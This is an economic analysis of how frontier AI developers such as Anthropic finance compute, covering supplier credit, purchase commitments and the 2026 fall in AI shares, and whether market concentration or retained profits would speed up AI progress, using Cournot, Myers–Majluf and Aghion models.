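Anthropic has similar arrangements with several suppliers. Smalera (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1*, described an agreement in which Amazon invests in Anthropic and Anthropic commits to spend over $100 billion on Amazon's cloud. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, found that some of the suppliers' funding is conditional. Amazon's depends on computing capacity, and Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets. A developer that falls behind could therefore lose this funding when it most needs it.

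Broadcom, a chip company through which Anthropic leases Google's chips, offers Anthropic credit by letting it defer rent, rather than by buying shares or lending cash. Under an agreement that took effect in March 2026, Anthropic can pay its quarterly rental fees with notes, which are promises to pay later, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a breach period, and each quarter's interest is added to the debt. At 9%, a $1 billion fee left unpaid for five years would grow to about $1.56 billion.

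These notes let Anthropic use chips before it has the cash to pay for them, which helps a developer whose revenue is growing quickly. They also put more of the risk on Broadcom, which must pay to make the chips and may wait years for the rent.

Suppliers also report gains on their investments before they receive any cash. Cape Fear Advisors noted that Amazon recorded a $12.3 billion gain in a single quarter, mainly from its Anthropic stock. If the value of AI developers fell, a supplier could have to reverse such gains just as its customers cut their orders. Circular financing thus gives developers access to profits elsewhere in the supply chain, but it also puts those profits at risk if the developers fail.

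### Anthropic's $895 billion of commitments

Anthropic amended its filing in November to disclose about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the company as saying that "substantially all" of it relates to compute and infrastructure. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that at least $121.3 billion will go to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft. Anthropic owes these minimums even if it doesn't use the capacity, but pays only as the cloud companies deliver it.

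Anthropic has a strong reason to sign long contracts. It spent $5 billion on the expensive short-term compute behind its third-quarter loss. Nolan reported that Anthropic expects to replace this compute with cheaper capacity from its own dedicated infrastructure, which much of the $895 billion will pay for.

Sacra gives the timing of the payments.

| Period | Amount due | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
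| October 2026 to September 2027 | $69.8 billion | $70 billion |
| October 2027 to the end of 2030 | $377.7 billion | $116 billion |
| 2031 to 2045 | about $448 billion | $30 billion |

Anthropic looks able to cover the first year of payments. At the end of September, before its share sale, it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit, about twice what falls due in that year. The following years are harder to cover. If compute stays at 57% of revenue, Anthropic needs about $205 billion a year in revenue to spend $116 billion a year on compute. That is three times its third-quarter pace. It would reach that level in under nine months if revenue kept growing by 47% a quarter, but growth has already slowed sharply.

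The total also excludes another $150–175 billion in estimated compute payments, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). But most of the payments after 2030 are far enough away that Anthropic may be able to renegotiate them or find other users for the capacity.

Long commitments also help suppliers borrow, because a cloud company can show lenders that a developer has signed a contract to rent the data center. The lenders then depend on the developer's future sales, and on investors who may have to cover any shortfall.

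### The autumn fall in AI shares

Investors became more cautious in the autumn of 2026. On November 5 the technology-heavy Nasdaq Composite fell 5.5% and ended about 12% below its October record, according to The Next Web's *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (2026). Reuters, in *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year* (2026), reported that investors were worried about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data center construction. An index of chip shares lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

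Later that month, the Bank of England warned of growing financial risks from AI borrowing. The largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds in 2026, Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (2026). The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque", qualities that make it easier for trouble in one part of the system to spread. It thought share prices still looked "stretched" on some measures, even after the fall.

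Lower share prices make it more expensive to raise money by issuing shares. If a company's share price falls by 12%, it has to issue about 14% more shares to raise the same amount, which leaves its existing owners with a smaller part of the company. Companies that pay for data centers from their own cash flow avoid this cost, although their owners may still press them to spend less.

The fall did not stop the largest deals. Anthropic completed its record share sale later in November, and in December analysts forecast more capital spending by the cloud companies than they had in August. A longer fall could have a larger effect. S&P Global says earlier investment booms ended when the return on the next investment no longer exceeded the cost of financing it, and companies then cut back. It saw the main danger in companies switching from cash to debt before returns had justified the spending.

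### How much rests on profits?

The simplest estimate for the cloud companies compares capital spending with operating cash flow. In June 2026, 24/7 Wall St. reported that Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would spend over $700 billion in the year, or about 90% of their operating cash flow, which implies a cash flow of roughly $780 billion. By December, analysts expected the five-company group to spend slightly more than it took in. On this measure, the companies' own cash flow could have covered nearly all of the 2026 build-out if they had used it for nothing else.

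Outside capital plays a much larger role when measured by the amounts the companies raised. More than $300 billion of bonds, plus about $120 billion of new shares from Alphabet and Meta, equals more than half of the roughly $750 billion that the five companies planned to spend. But some of the bonds may replace old debt, and some of the money may pay dividends, buy stakes in developers or stay in the bank. Outside capital therefore paid for somewhere between almost none and a little over half of the construction.

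Outside capital matters more for the growth of spending than for its level. Vanguard's figures show capital spending rising by $361 billion in 2026. If cash flow was about $780 billion after growing by 23%, it rose by about $145 billion, or two-fifths of the extra spending. The companies had to cover the rest by raising money or using cash they would once have saved or paid to shareholders. FactSet found a similar change over a longer period, with new debt rising from 9% of capital spending in fiscal 2024 to 32% in the year to mid-2026.

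An analyst quoted by Saxena (2026), in *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*, expected the four largest cloud companies to spend $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their underlying businesses would generate. The companies would have to cover that gap, a third of their spending, with savings and outside capital. Other spending forecasts are much higher, so the gap could be larger.

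Existing profits pay for chips directly and also support the borrowing. Alphabet's long-term debt was $46.5 billion at the end of 2025, and its first-quarter bond sale brought that to about $78 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet earns that much operating profit in less than six months. Its lenders can expect repayment from search advertising even if its AI investments fail. Analysts expect the five cloud companies' combined debt minus cash to reach $311 billion in fiscal 2027, about five months of the four largest companies' operating cash flow.

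S&P Global Ratings' *AI Infrastructure Investment To Exceed $1.3 Trillion By 2027* (2026) describes a growing role for leases and guarantees, which can commit a company to large payments without appearing as ordinary debt. An S&P executive warned that the cloud companies may owe more than public information shows, according to EconoTimes' *S&P Executive Says Hyperscalers May Carry More AI Debt Than Is Visible* (2026).

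Developers without an older business to support them have to give investors another reason to invest. Anthropic can now point to its own revenue, but it still pays Broadcom 9% on its notes, when the US government was borrowing for ten years at about 4.5%. The cloud companies are counting on about $1 trillion in future payments from Anthropic and OpenAI. Profits from search, advertising and office software back much of the current borrowing, but the developers' contracts are the main reason to expect that so many new data centers will pay for themselves.

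## How could retained profits buy faster progress than outside capital?

A dollar of profit buys as many chips as a dollar from an investor. The argument's fourth premise is that retained profit pays for training sooner or on a larger scale than other money would. To support it, there must be a reason why investors would not supply the same dollar just as soon. Economists call money from a firm's own cash flow internal finance, and money from borrowing or selling shares external finance. They have several explanations for why external finance can cost more or be unavailable. Most concern ordinary industrial research, and some fit AI developers better than others.

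### Schumpeter's case for large firms

Joseph Schumpeter argued in *Capitalism, Socialism and Democracy* (1942) that in practice there are "superior methods available to the monopolist". The textbook conclusion that a monopolist charges more and produces less than competing firms would, he wrote, is true only if both use the same methods. He attributed this advantage partly to money, since a modern company sets up a research department as soon as it feels it can afford one. But he also thought that, outside public utilities, a single seller could usually keep its position for decades only by not behaving like a monopolist.

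ITIF's *Schumpeter's Vindication* (2025), a think tank's defense of this view, cites an analysis of 655 estimates from 95 studies, which found that larger firms were on average more innovative. But firm size is only indirect evidence of market power, since a large firm can face strong competitors and a small one can have a market to itself. *Innovation, Firm Size and Market Structure*, an OECD survey, found little support for Schumpeter on either size or market power. Above a certain size, research spending rose roughly in proportion to firm size, so one large company spends about as much on research as two companies half as big.

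The survey did find exceptions in industries where projects have high sunk costs (money a firm can't recover if the project fails) and research has economies of scale. Frontier training has both, so AI is one of the industries where Schumpeter is most likely to be right.

### Why outside money can cost more

Franco Modigliani and Merton Miller showed in 1958 that, in a perfect capital market, how a firm pays for a project does not affect whether the project is worth doing. Any advantage of retained profits must therefore come from how real markets differ from that ideal.

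One difference is that managers know more about their company than investors do. *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions* (Myers and Majluf, 1984) gives an example of how this can stop a good project. A company has no cash and needs $100 million for an investment. Its existing business is equally likely to be worth $150 million or $50 million, and only its managers know which. The investment would add $20 million of value, after its cost, if the business is worth $150 million, and $10 million if it is worth $50 million.

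Investors who can't tell whether the company is the stronger or the weaker one value it at $115 million, the average of $170 million and $60 million. In return for $100 million they want 100/215 of the shares, or about 47%. If the company is the stronger one, it will be worth $270 million after the investment, and the original shareholders' 53% will be worth $144 million, less than the $150 million they would have had without the project. Managers who act for those shareholders will therefore turn the project down. Investors can work this out, so they take a share sale as a sign that the company is weak and pay less for the shares. With $100 million in the bank, the company would have done the project whether it was strong or weak.

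The example depends on the project being only modestly good. Myers and Majluf found that if it added $100 million to the stronger company instead of $20 million, the company would sell its shares too cheaply and still come out ahead. With their numbers, selling becomes worthwhile at about $27 million, provided investors expect the company to sell shares whether it is strong or weak. Frontier developers tend to think their next model will be worth many times what it costs. If they are right, having to sell shares at a discount should rarely deter them from raising outside capital.

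Managers could also remove the problem by showing investors their evidence, but Hall and Lerner (2009) point out in *The Financing of R&D and Innovation* that a firm that reveals enough to convince investors may also reveal enough to help its competitors. According to earlier surveys they cite, imitating an invention can cost up to 50–75% as much as the original. A lab that has found a cheaper way to train models therefore has good reason to keep it secret, even from potential investors.

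Lenders also worry about what they could sell if the borrower failed. Half or more of ordinary research spending goes on the salaries of scientists and engineers, and much of the knowledge they produce leaves when they do, so banks prefer buildings and machines as collateral. AI developers are unusual because about 70% of Anthropic's expected expenses in 2025 were for compute, and another customer can use a data center if the first one goes bankrupt. That makes it easier for cloud companies to borrow and build, but it helps less if a developer rents its chips and owns mainly a model, which a better one may overtake within months.

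Debt also requires regular payments, often before research has earned anything, and a research program loses staff if those payments force it to stop and start. This is a smaller problem for a developer that can sell a model soon after training it than for one that works for years without a product. Taxes can add to the cost of new shares. If investors want a 10% return and pay 20% tax on both dividends and capital gains, then under Hall and Lerner's formulas a project must earn 10% if it is funded with retained profits and 12.5% if it is funded with new shares.

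Internal finance also has a weakness, because managers who don't have to persuade investors may spend spare cash on nicer offices or on expanding the company beyond what is profitable. Having to ask investors for money is inconvenient, but it can also stop a bad training run.

### Do firms invest more when they have more cash?

Hall and Lerner describe the ideal test as giving firms extra cash for reasons unrelated to their prospects and seeing whether they invest it or pass it on to shareholders. Economists have rarely had such an experiment to study, so they have mostly looked at whether investment rises and falls with cash flow.

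Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen (1988), in *Financing Constraints and Corporate Investment*, studied 422 American manufacturers from 1970 to 1984. They grouped the firms by dividends, because a firm that pays large dividends can cut them when it needs money, while one that already keeps nearly all its profits may have no cheap source of money left. They also controlled for each firm's stock market value relative to the cost of replacing its assets, because firms with good prospects both earn more and invest more.

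Among the 49 firms that paid the lowest dividends, an extra dollar of cash flow was associated with 46 cents of extra investment in plant and equipment. The figure was 36 cents for the middle group and 23 cents for the 334 firms that paid the most. The lowest-dividend group's figure was 67 cents in 1970–75, before most of those firms appeared in the study's investment database, and it fell steadily as later years were added to the sample. That decline would be expected if outside money becomes easier to get once investors know a company.

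For their 1997 paper *Do Investment-Cash Flow Sensitivities Provide Useful Measures of Financing Constraints?*, Kaplan and Zingales read the annual reports of the same 49 firms. They found that the firm could have invested more if it had wanted to in 85% of the company-years, and that its ability to do so was in some doubt in the other 15%. Hewlett-Packard, one of the 49, said in its 1982 report that paying its own way had never constrained its growth. Investment also followed cash flow most closely in the firms that seemed least short of money.

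Their paper also explains why the strength of that link is a poor measure of how financially constrained a firm is. Suppose each extra dollar of outside money costs more than the last, and each extra dollar of investment earns less. An extra dollar of a firm's own cash then raises its investment by s/(s + d), where s is how fast outside money gets more expensive and d is how fast returns fall. If the two are equal, the firm invests 50 cents of the dollar. A poorer, more constrained firm may be at a point where returns fall three times as fast, and it would invest only 25 cents.

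Fazzari, Hubbard and Petersen replied in *Investment-cash flow sensitivities are useful* that this model did not capture their method, and that Kaplan and Zingales had misjudged which firms were constrained. The theoretical objection leaves part of the original finding intact, since in the model cash matters to any firm for which outside money gets more expensive. The annual reports are more damaging, because if most of these firms could have invested more and chose not to, their spending followed their cash for some other reason, such as caution or good news about demand.

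Two later studies depend less on an economist's judgment of which firms are short of money. *Internal Finance and Investment* used a 1936–37 American tax on profits that companies kept instead of paying out. A firm could avoid the tax by distributing its profits and raising new money from outside, so a firm that chose to pay it showed that outside money would have cost it more. Almost a quarter of the 273 manufacturers studied kept over 40% of their earnings despite the tax. Their investment moved with their cash flow, while firms that paid out more showed no such link.

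Mezzanotti and Simcoe (2024), in *Research and/or Development?*, studied companies that had to refinance debt during the 2008 financial crisis. Firms usually agree on due dates years ahead, so having a loan come due in 2008 was largely bad luck. These companies cut R&D substantially, mostly in basic and applied research, with much smaller cuts to product development, and after three years the effects showed in their patents too. If funding tightened in the same way for AI developers, one with cash reserves could continue its exploratory research while a competitor without them cut work that didn't help its next release.

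Hall and Lerner conclude that small and new firms face a higher cost of capital for research, and that the evidence for large firms is mixed. In American high-technology industries between 1990 and 2004, cash flow and share sales strongly affected research at young firms but had little effect at mature ones. Acharya and Xu found that a stock market listing helps innovation in industries that need a lot of outside capital, so young firms short of money can raise it by selling shares as well as from profits.

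In AI, the firms with the largest monopoly profits probably gain the least speed from them. Alphabet could borrow for almost any training run it wanted. An extra dollar of profit would matter more to a developer without a rich parent company, especially a young one whose investors were losing confidence, but such developers have so far earned little or no monopoly profit.

### From three developers to one

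Suppose nevertheless that developers can spend only what they earn. The earlier Cournot example shows how much concentration could then add. Its profit figures follow from supposing that customers will pay a price P = a – bQ when developers sell Q answers in total, and that each answer costs c. With n developers, each sells (a – c)/(b(n + 1)) answers at a margin of (a – c)/(n + 1). Multiplying the two gives each developer's profit:

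(a – c)² / (b(n + 1)²)

If n developers each earn a profit proportional to 1/(n + 1)², the industry's total profit is proportional to n/(n + 1)². Total profit falls as n rises because a developer that sells more lowers the price for everyone but bears only part of the loss.

If a monopolist would earn 100, three competing developers would earn 25 each, or 75 in total. Moving from three developers to one raises the industry's profit by a third and quadruples profit per developer. If each developer puts all its profit into one training run and the price of compute stays the same, the largest run becomes four times as big.

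According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026), training compute for frontier language models grows fivefold a year, or doubles every 5.2 months. A fourfold increase is two doublings, so the monopolist's run would come about ten months ahead of schedule. The table shows the same calculation for other numbers of developers.

| Developers | Profit of each | Industry profit | Largest run's delay compared with a monopolist |
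|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | none |
| 2 | 44 | 89 | 6 months |
| 3 | 25 | 75 | 10 months |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 14 months |
| 5 | 11 | 56 | 16 months |

The monopolist's gain in compute is a one-time increase. If the largest run would otherwise have used 1, 5 and 25 units of compute in three successive years, the monopolist's uses 4, 20 and 100. The monopolist stays ten months ahead, but compute grows fivefold a year in both cases. Growth would be permanently faster only if the monopolist's advantage kept widening, and nothing in this model makes that happen.

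A fourfold advantage in money, enough for two doublings of compute, buys more time when frontier compute is growing slowly. Epoch AI found that the time developers spend on a training run has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and that runs longer than about nine months probably aren't worthwhile. Frontier developers would reach that limit around 2027. If runs then stopped getting longer, annual growth in compute would fall from fivefold to about 3.6-fold, and two doublings would take 13 months. They would take 18 months if frontier compute could grow only as fast as the computing power of newly sold AI chips, which doubles every nine months.

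Outside capital changes the result much more. If each of the three developers earns 25 and raises another 75 from investors, each has a budget of 100. A monopolist that earned 100 and raised the same 75 would have a budget of 175, and the gain would shrink from ten months to about four. If investors supplied only what was missing from a fixed budget of 100, the monopolist's profit would replace their money and training would go no faster. But if they lent three dollars for each dollar of profit, the monopolist's budget would be 400 and the gain would again be ten months. Lenders to the cloud companies do consider existing profits, so outside money can sometimes magnify the effect of monopoly rent.

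### When profits compound

The calculation so far leaves out how a larger training run affects later profits. A larger run produces a better model, which attracts customers whose payments fund an even larger run. The gain could therefore grow with each run rather than occur only once.

The effect of retained profits depends on how strongly training raises profit. In a simple model, each round's profit is proportional to the previous training budget raised to the power α, and the developer spends all of that profit on the next run. If α is 0, training has no effect on later profit. If α is 0.5, doubling the training budget raises profit by 41%, and if α is 1, it doubles profit. The next table gives the monopolist's training budget as a multiple of what each of three competitors would spend if they also reinvested all their profit.

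| Round of training | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 |
| 3 | 4 | 11 | 64 |
| 4 | 4 | 13 | 256 |
| Eventually | 4 | 16 | no limit |

With α at 0.5, reinvestment doubles the original gain from two doublings of compute to four, which take about 21 months at the present pace. After that, the monopolist is again a fixed distance ahead. Concentration produces a permanently higher growth rate only when α is at least 1.

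Nobody has a good estimate of α for frontier AI. Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 was about thirteen times that of a year earlier, while its compute spending was about four times as high. Taken at face value, these numbers imply an α well above 1. But part of the revenue came from better training methods and from customers who were just learning to use AI, and Anthropic also bought more compute because it had more customers to serve. This growth happened in a market with several strong competitors, so the loop can start without a monopoly.

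An α of 1 could not last in any case, because the developer would run out of chips to buy. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total because they started with a small share of it. Once they use most of it, their growth will depend on how quickly the industry can make more chips, and extra profit will increasingly go toward higher chip prices.

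### Investors with deep pockets

If reinvested profits can grow this quickly, investors have good reason to supply the money before the profits arrive. An online debate about whether one AI project could pull ahead of the rest of the world centered on this point. One participant thought that a leading project could keep its inventions to itself and operate for years on money from investors or a wealthy parent company. The participant argued that companies with astounding technology would have no trouble finding people to pay for it.

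The other participant thought that a project that refused to sell what it made would fall behind competitors that did sell, because it would have less money for compute and for access to other companies' inventions. If AI made the economy grow very fast, a developer that reinvested its revenue could become much richer than even a wealthy backer within a few years. The first participant agreed about the long run but not about the first few years.

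Outside capital buys faster progress at the start, when a developer has little profit to reinvest, but retained profits matter more as the sums outgrow what any backer can provide. Suppose investors give one project $50 billion a year, while a competitor starts with $10 billion of profit and triples its budget every year by reinvesting. The competitor spends $10 billion, $30 billion, $90 billion and then $270 billion. It passes the investor-funded project in annual spending in the third year and in total spending in the fourth.

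The second participant also doubted that investors would overlook a chance this large. If scale mattered so much that a project with a small fraction of the world's compute could leave everyone else behind, the market would be making a huge mistake by leaving compute spread among many projects. This is a strong objection to the idea that frontier developers are short of money. Myers and Majluf's example of how good projects can go unfunded applies best to modest projects that investors know little about, whereas the leading developers are now among the most closely watched companies in the world.

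Sales also make outside money easier to get, because investors can check a lab's revenue more easily than its research plans. Venture capitalists, who buy shares in young companies, limit the risk from what they can't check by investing in stages and reviewing results before each new round. Hall and Lerner report that they monitor most closely in early-stage and high-technology companies, where investors know least. OpenAI and Anthropic grew through successive rounds of this kind before Anthropic sold shares to the public, so neither had to wait for profits.

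The amount investors will supply affects the pace of AI much more than the interest rate they charge. Broadcom charges Anthropic 9%, which after a year adds about 4% to what Anthropic would repay at the American government's borrowing rate. If Anthropic had a fixed sum to repay with, it could buy about 4% less compute, which would delay it by ten days at the present rate of growth. Over three years, the delay would be about a month. A developer that could raise only half the money it needed would lose five months.

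That amount can change quickly and for reasons unrelated to any one developer. The annual flow of money into American venture funds rose tenfold in the early 1980s and then fell steadily from 1987 to 1991. Studies of the boom and bust in share prices between 1998 and 2002 found that firms relied heavily on their cash reserves to keep research spending steady. But those reserves need not come from profits. Anthropic's come mostly from investors, and they would be just as useful for keeping its research spending steady in a bad year.

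### Pooling everyone's compute

Most of the fourfold gain in the Cournot example comes from pooling profits, and the rest comes from monopoly rent. If the three developers put their combined 75 (25 each) into a single training run, it would be three times as large as any of their separate runs, even if they kept competing for customers. Charging the monopoly price raises the total from 75 to 100, a further increase of a third. At the present pace, pooling accounts for about eight of the ten months and the extra rent for about two.

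Besides saving duplicated work, pooling would let a merged developer run experiments that need more compute than any of the three has alone, such as testing whether a method that works in a small model still works in a much larger one.

Forethought, a research organization, considered an extreme version of this in its 2024 analysis of whether the West should merge its projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people. Forethought expected some speedup from the combined compute but could not say whether it would outweigh the effects that would slow development. A single project would probably be more bureaucratic, and fewer projects could mean less innovation. Merging might also provoke China to slow American development, for instance by blockading Taiwan.

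Suppose three developers pursue different ideas, and each has a 30% chance in a given year of finding a method that halves the compute needed for a model of a given quality. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 – 0.7³, or 66%. If they merge and pursue only one idea, the chance falls to 30%. If discoveries spread quickly through the field, the merger therefore loses an average of 0.36 of a doubling a year, or nearly two months of progress. Pooling gains eight months only once, while this loss recurs every year, so the total loss exceeds the gain after a little over four years.

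A merged developer could avoid the loss by keeping three teams on three ideas. It could also apply a discovery to all of its compute at once, whereas separate companies would have to copy the discovery from each other first. But all three teams would depend on a single research director for their compute.

One reader of Forethought's analysis put more weight on management than on compute. Progress depends on thousands of small decisions about whom to hire and promote, which research to pursue, how to debug a failed training run and what tools to build. A badly run organization with ten times the budget might get less done than a well-run one. The reader thought a single project would probably be worse run than the best of several competing companies, and guessed that merging the companies would slow AI down. Investors were already willing to pay for very large projects, so there was less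 to gain from a merger.

If three equal developers merged, they would have to waste two-thirds of their combined compute before they fell back to the pace of one of them. That is a lot of waste, but the reader was comparing the merged project with the best-run developer, which may get far more out of its compute than the others do. A co-author of the analysis tentatively agreed in reply that centralization was more likely to slow progress, but had not worked out how much more compute a central project would have, and said that a very large increase could change the answer.

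That increase has a limit. OpenAI had 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so a project that took over all of it would have had seven to ten times as much as OpenAI, an increase that takes 14 to 17 months at the present pace. A Western project would get less, since some of the world's chips are in China. It would also have to take chips away from paying customers, giving up much of the revenue that pays for the next data centers.

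Competition for customers may never lead to such a merger because, as Forethought pointed out, a second project can cover its costs if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train.

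## Would a firm with market power want to move faster?

A dominant developer could afford a larger training run than its rivals but still have little reason to hurry, because it already earns money from its current model and a better one would take many of that model's customers. Whether it wants to move faster depends mostly on what would happen to its profit if it didn't release a better model.

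### The replacement effect

In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, Gilbert (2006) defines a firm's incentive to innovate as the difference between what it earns if it invests in research and what it earns if it doesn't. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow used this difference to compare a monopolist that faces no threat of entry with a firm in a competitive industry.

Suppose a monopolist earns 100 from its current product and would earn 150 from a better one, so innovating gains it only 50. An entrant that earned nothing before would gain all 150 if the better product took all of the old one's customers. If the research costs 90, the entrant will do it and the monopolist won't. Economists call this the replacement effect, because much of the monopolist's new profit replaces profit it already had.

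An entrant gains less if the old product still sells. In the Cournot example used earlier, suppose a cheaper production method would raise a monopolist's profit from 100 to 150, a gain of 50. An entrant with that method would still gain much more, earning 93 while the former monopolist earned 27 with the old method. Economists call an innovation drastic if the old technology can't compete with it. In this example, a cheaper method would have to quadruple monopoly profit to be drastic.

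Arrow's argument was about cheaper production, whereas a new AI model is a new product. A monopolist can keep selling the old model cheaply to customers who won't pay for the best, and charge others more for the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* shows that this can reverse Arrow's ranking. If an entrant would earn 93 from the new model alone, a monopolist already earning 100 from the old one has the stronger incentive when selling both would earn it more than 193. But Gilbert points out that this advantage disappears if the new product makes the old one obsolete, so the monopolist's incentive depends on how many customers remain content with the old model.

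### A monopolist with something to lose

Arrow's monopolist can wait because no one else can take its market. In 1982, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery modeled a monopolist that could lose its market to an entrant. The two firms compete for a patent, and whichever spends more on research is certain to get it.

In the Cournot example, the monopolist earns 150 if it wins the patent and 27 if it loses, so it would pay up to 123 to win. The entrant would pay at most 93. The difference of 30 is the profit lost to competition, since a monopolist would earn 150 with the new method and the two firms would earn 120 in total. If the innovation is drastic, the loser earns nothing, and each firm would pay up to 150.

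| Situation | Value to the monopolist | Value to the entrant |
|---|---|---|
| No threat of entry, old product becomes worthless | 50 | 150 |
| No threat of entry, old product still sells | 50 | 93 |
| Entrant will innovate if the monopolist doesn't, old product becomes worthless | 150 | 150 |
| Entrant will innovate if the monopolist doesn't, old product still sells | 123 | 93 |

A real monopolist is usually unsure whether an entrant will succeed. If the entrant's chance of success is q, a monopolist that doesn't innovate expects to earn 100(1 – q) + 27q, so its gain from innovating is 50 + 73q. That is more than the entrant's gain of 93 only if q is above 59%. If the entrant's success would make the old product worthless, the monopolist's gain is 50 + 100q, which is less than the entrant's gain of 150 unless entry is certain.

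The economist Jennifer Reinganum found the same pattern in 1983 with a fuller model, in which more research makes a discovery more likely but never certain. For a drastic innovation, the monopolist invests less than its challenger. For smaller innovations, Gilbert notes plausible examples in which the monopolist invests more than twice as much as a potential entrant.

The motive to keep others out also weakens when there are several incumbents, as there are in frontier AI, because an incumbent that blocks entry bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with its rivals. Suppose a small improvement would let an outsider into the market. In the Cournot example, a monopolist's profit would fall from 100 to 44, so it would pay up to 56 to prevent entry, while the outsider would pay up to 44 to get in. With three incumbents, each one's profit would fall from 25 to 16, so each would pay only up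 to 9 to keep out an outsider willing to pay 16.

Gilbert and Newbery's result also requires that the patent be the only way into the market. A frontier developer has no such protection, because training a model doesn't stop anyone else from training a similar one.

Salant (1982), in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"*, also objected that if firms can resell patents, an entrant that is better at research will always win the contest. In the example, it could sell the patent to the monopolist for anything between 93 and 123. A dominant AI developer could similarly let a young lab take the risk and buy the lab if its method worked. The prospect of a sale would give the young lab more reason to innovate, even if the dominant developer did little research of its own.

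Gilbert later weighed the replacement effect against the motive to keep entrants out. In slides published by ITIF (2021), he asked whether antitrust law should presume that monopoly harms innovation, and answered "probably yes".

### Staying ahead without hurrying

A threat of entry may make a leader move only fast enough to stay ahead. Gilbert compares some research races to sailing, where the leading boat can block the others' wind and doesn't need to add sail. In economic models where a firm is sure to make the discovery once it has spent enough, a follower that is too far behind gives up, and the leader can then move at the pace it would choose without rivals. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* notes that in some of these models even a tiny lead is enough to make the follower give up.

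AI research is less predictable, so a follower has more reason to continue. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski, which Gilbert describes, a firm's chance of a discovery depends on its past research as well as its present spending, so a leader can spend less and rely on what it already knows. The follower always spends more than the leader if each addition to a firm's experience helps less than the one before. If each addition helps more, as might happen when AI systems do much of the research on their successors, the leader has a stronger reason to keep adding to its experience.

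### The inverted U

Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*, built a model in which more competition first raises innovation and then lowers it, an upside-down U on a graph. Each industry has two firms, which are either level or one step apart. Suppose a firm one step ahead earns 100 and its rival earns nothing. Level firms earn 50 each if they collude fully, and nothing if they compete fully on price.

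When a firm level with its rival pulls ahead, its profit rises from 50 to 100 under full collusion and from 0 to 100 under full competition. Competition therefore gives level firms more reason to innovate, which the paper calls the escape-competition effect. But it discourages laggards. A laggard that catches up goes from 0 to 50 under collusion, while under full competition it still earns nothing and gains only the chance to pull ahead later.

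The overall effect of competition on innovation depends on how much of the time rival firms are level in technology. When competition is weak, level firms have little reason to innovate, so most industries stay level and more competition speeds up innovation. When competition is strong, one firm soon pulls ahead and the other is slow to catch up. Most industries then contain a laggard, and more competition slows innovation.

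The table applies the paper's formulas to one set of assumptions. The rates and the total are relative to full collusion.

| Competition | Level firm's innovation rate | Laggard's catch-up rate | Time spent level | Total innovation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (level firms earn 50 each) | 100 | 100 | 45% | 100 |
| At the peak (level firms earn 19 each) | 140 | 86 | 33% | 104 |
| Full (level firms earn nothing) | 162 | 80 | 29% | 103 |

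Here, total innovation changes little even though each firm's behavior changes a lot. The relationship between competition and innovation also depends on how often laggards catch up by copying, without doing their own research. With no free copying, more competition always reduces innovation in this model. If free copying happens about a third faster than the table assumes, more competition always increases innovation, because firms soon draw level again and want to escape competition. AI followers catch up within months, which suggests that this escape-competition effect is strong in AI.

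Aghion and colleagues tested the theory on 311 British companies in 17 industries between 1973 and 1994. They counted each company's American patents, giving more weight to those that later patents cited often. They measured competition by the industry's average profit margin after subtracting a cost of capital, so a lower margin meant more competition.

Their fitted curve peaks at a margin of about 5% of sales. It predicts 36% fewer patents than at the peak when the margin is 10%, and 44% fewer when the margin is zero. Innovation might itself have changed the amount of competition, so they also estimated the curve using changes in competition that had little to do with innovation, such as those from privatizations and the European single market, and it kept its shape.

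When the test measures innovation by research spending instead of patents, the curve has the same shape, but the sample is much smaller and the result is not statistically significant. In 2013, Aamir Hashmi repeated the test on American manufacturers and found a mildly negative relationship between competition and innovation, with no hump. Hashmi attributed the difference to American firms being technologically level with their rivals less often.

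The British figures can't show how much competition would be best for AI. Nvidia's operating margin of 67% is so far above the margin at the fitted curve's peak that the curve would predict almost no innovation from Nvidia, which is plainly wrong. The economic model also assumes that whenever a leader innovates, its rival automatically copies the leader's previous technology and stays only one step behind. A leader in the model therefore never innovates, but a leading AI developer can get more than one step ahead.

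### Current rents and expected rents

A developer can use the rents it earns today to fund its next model, but its motive to build that model comes from the rents it expects the model to earn. That motive is weaker if the new model would displace the developer's current rents.

| Developer | Profit now | Profit with the new model | Gain | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure monopolist | 100 | 150 | 50 | Can pay the 90 but doesn't want to |
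| Developer with strong rivals now | 40 | 150 | 110 | Wants to pay, and needs 50 from investors |
| Developer whose new model rivals will soon copy | 40 | 60 | 20 | Doesn't want to pay |

A firm therefore has the most reason to innovate when it faces strong competition today but expects little after its next release. The argument that concentration speeds up AI because rich firms can pay for bigger training runs holds only if those firms also expect enough extra profit from the runs.

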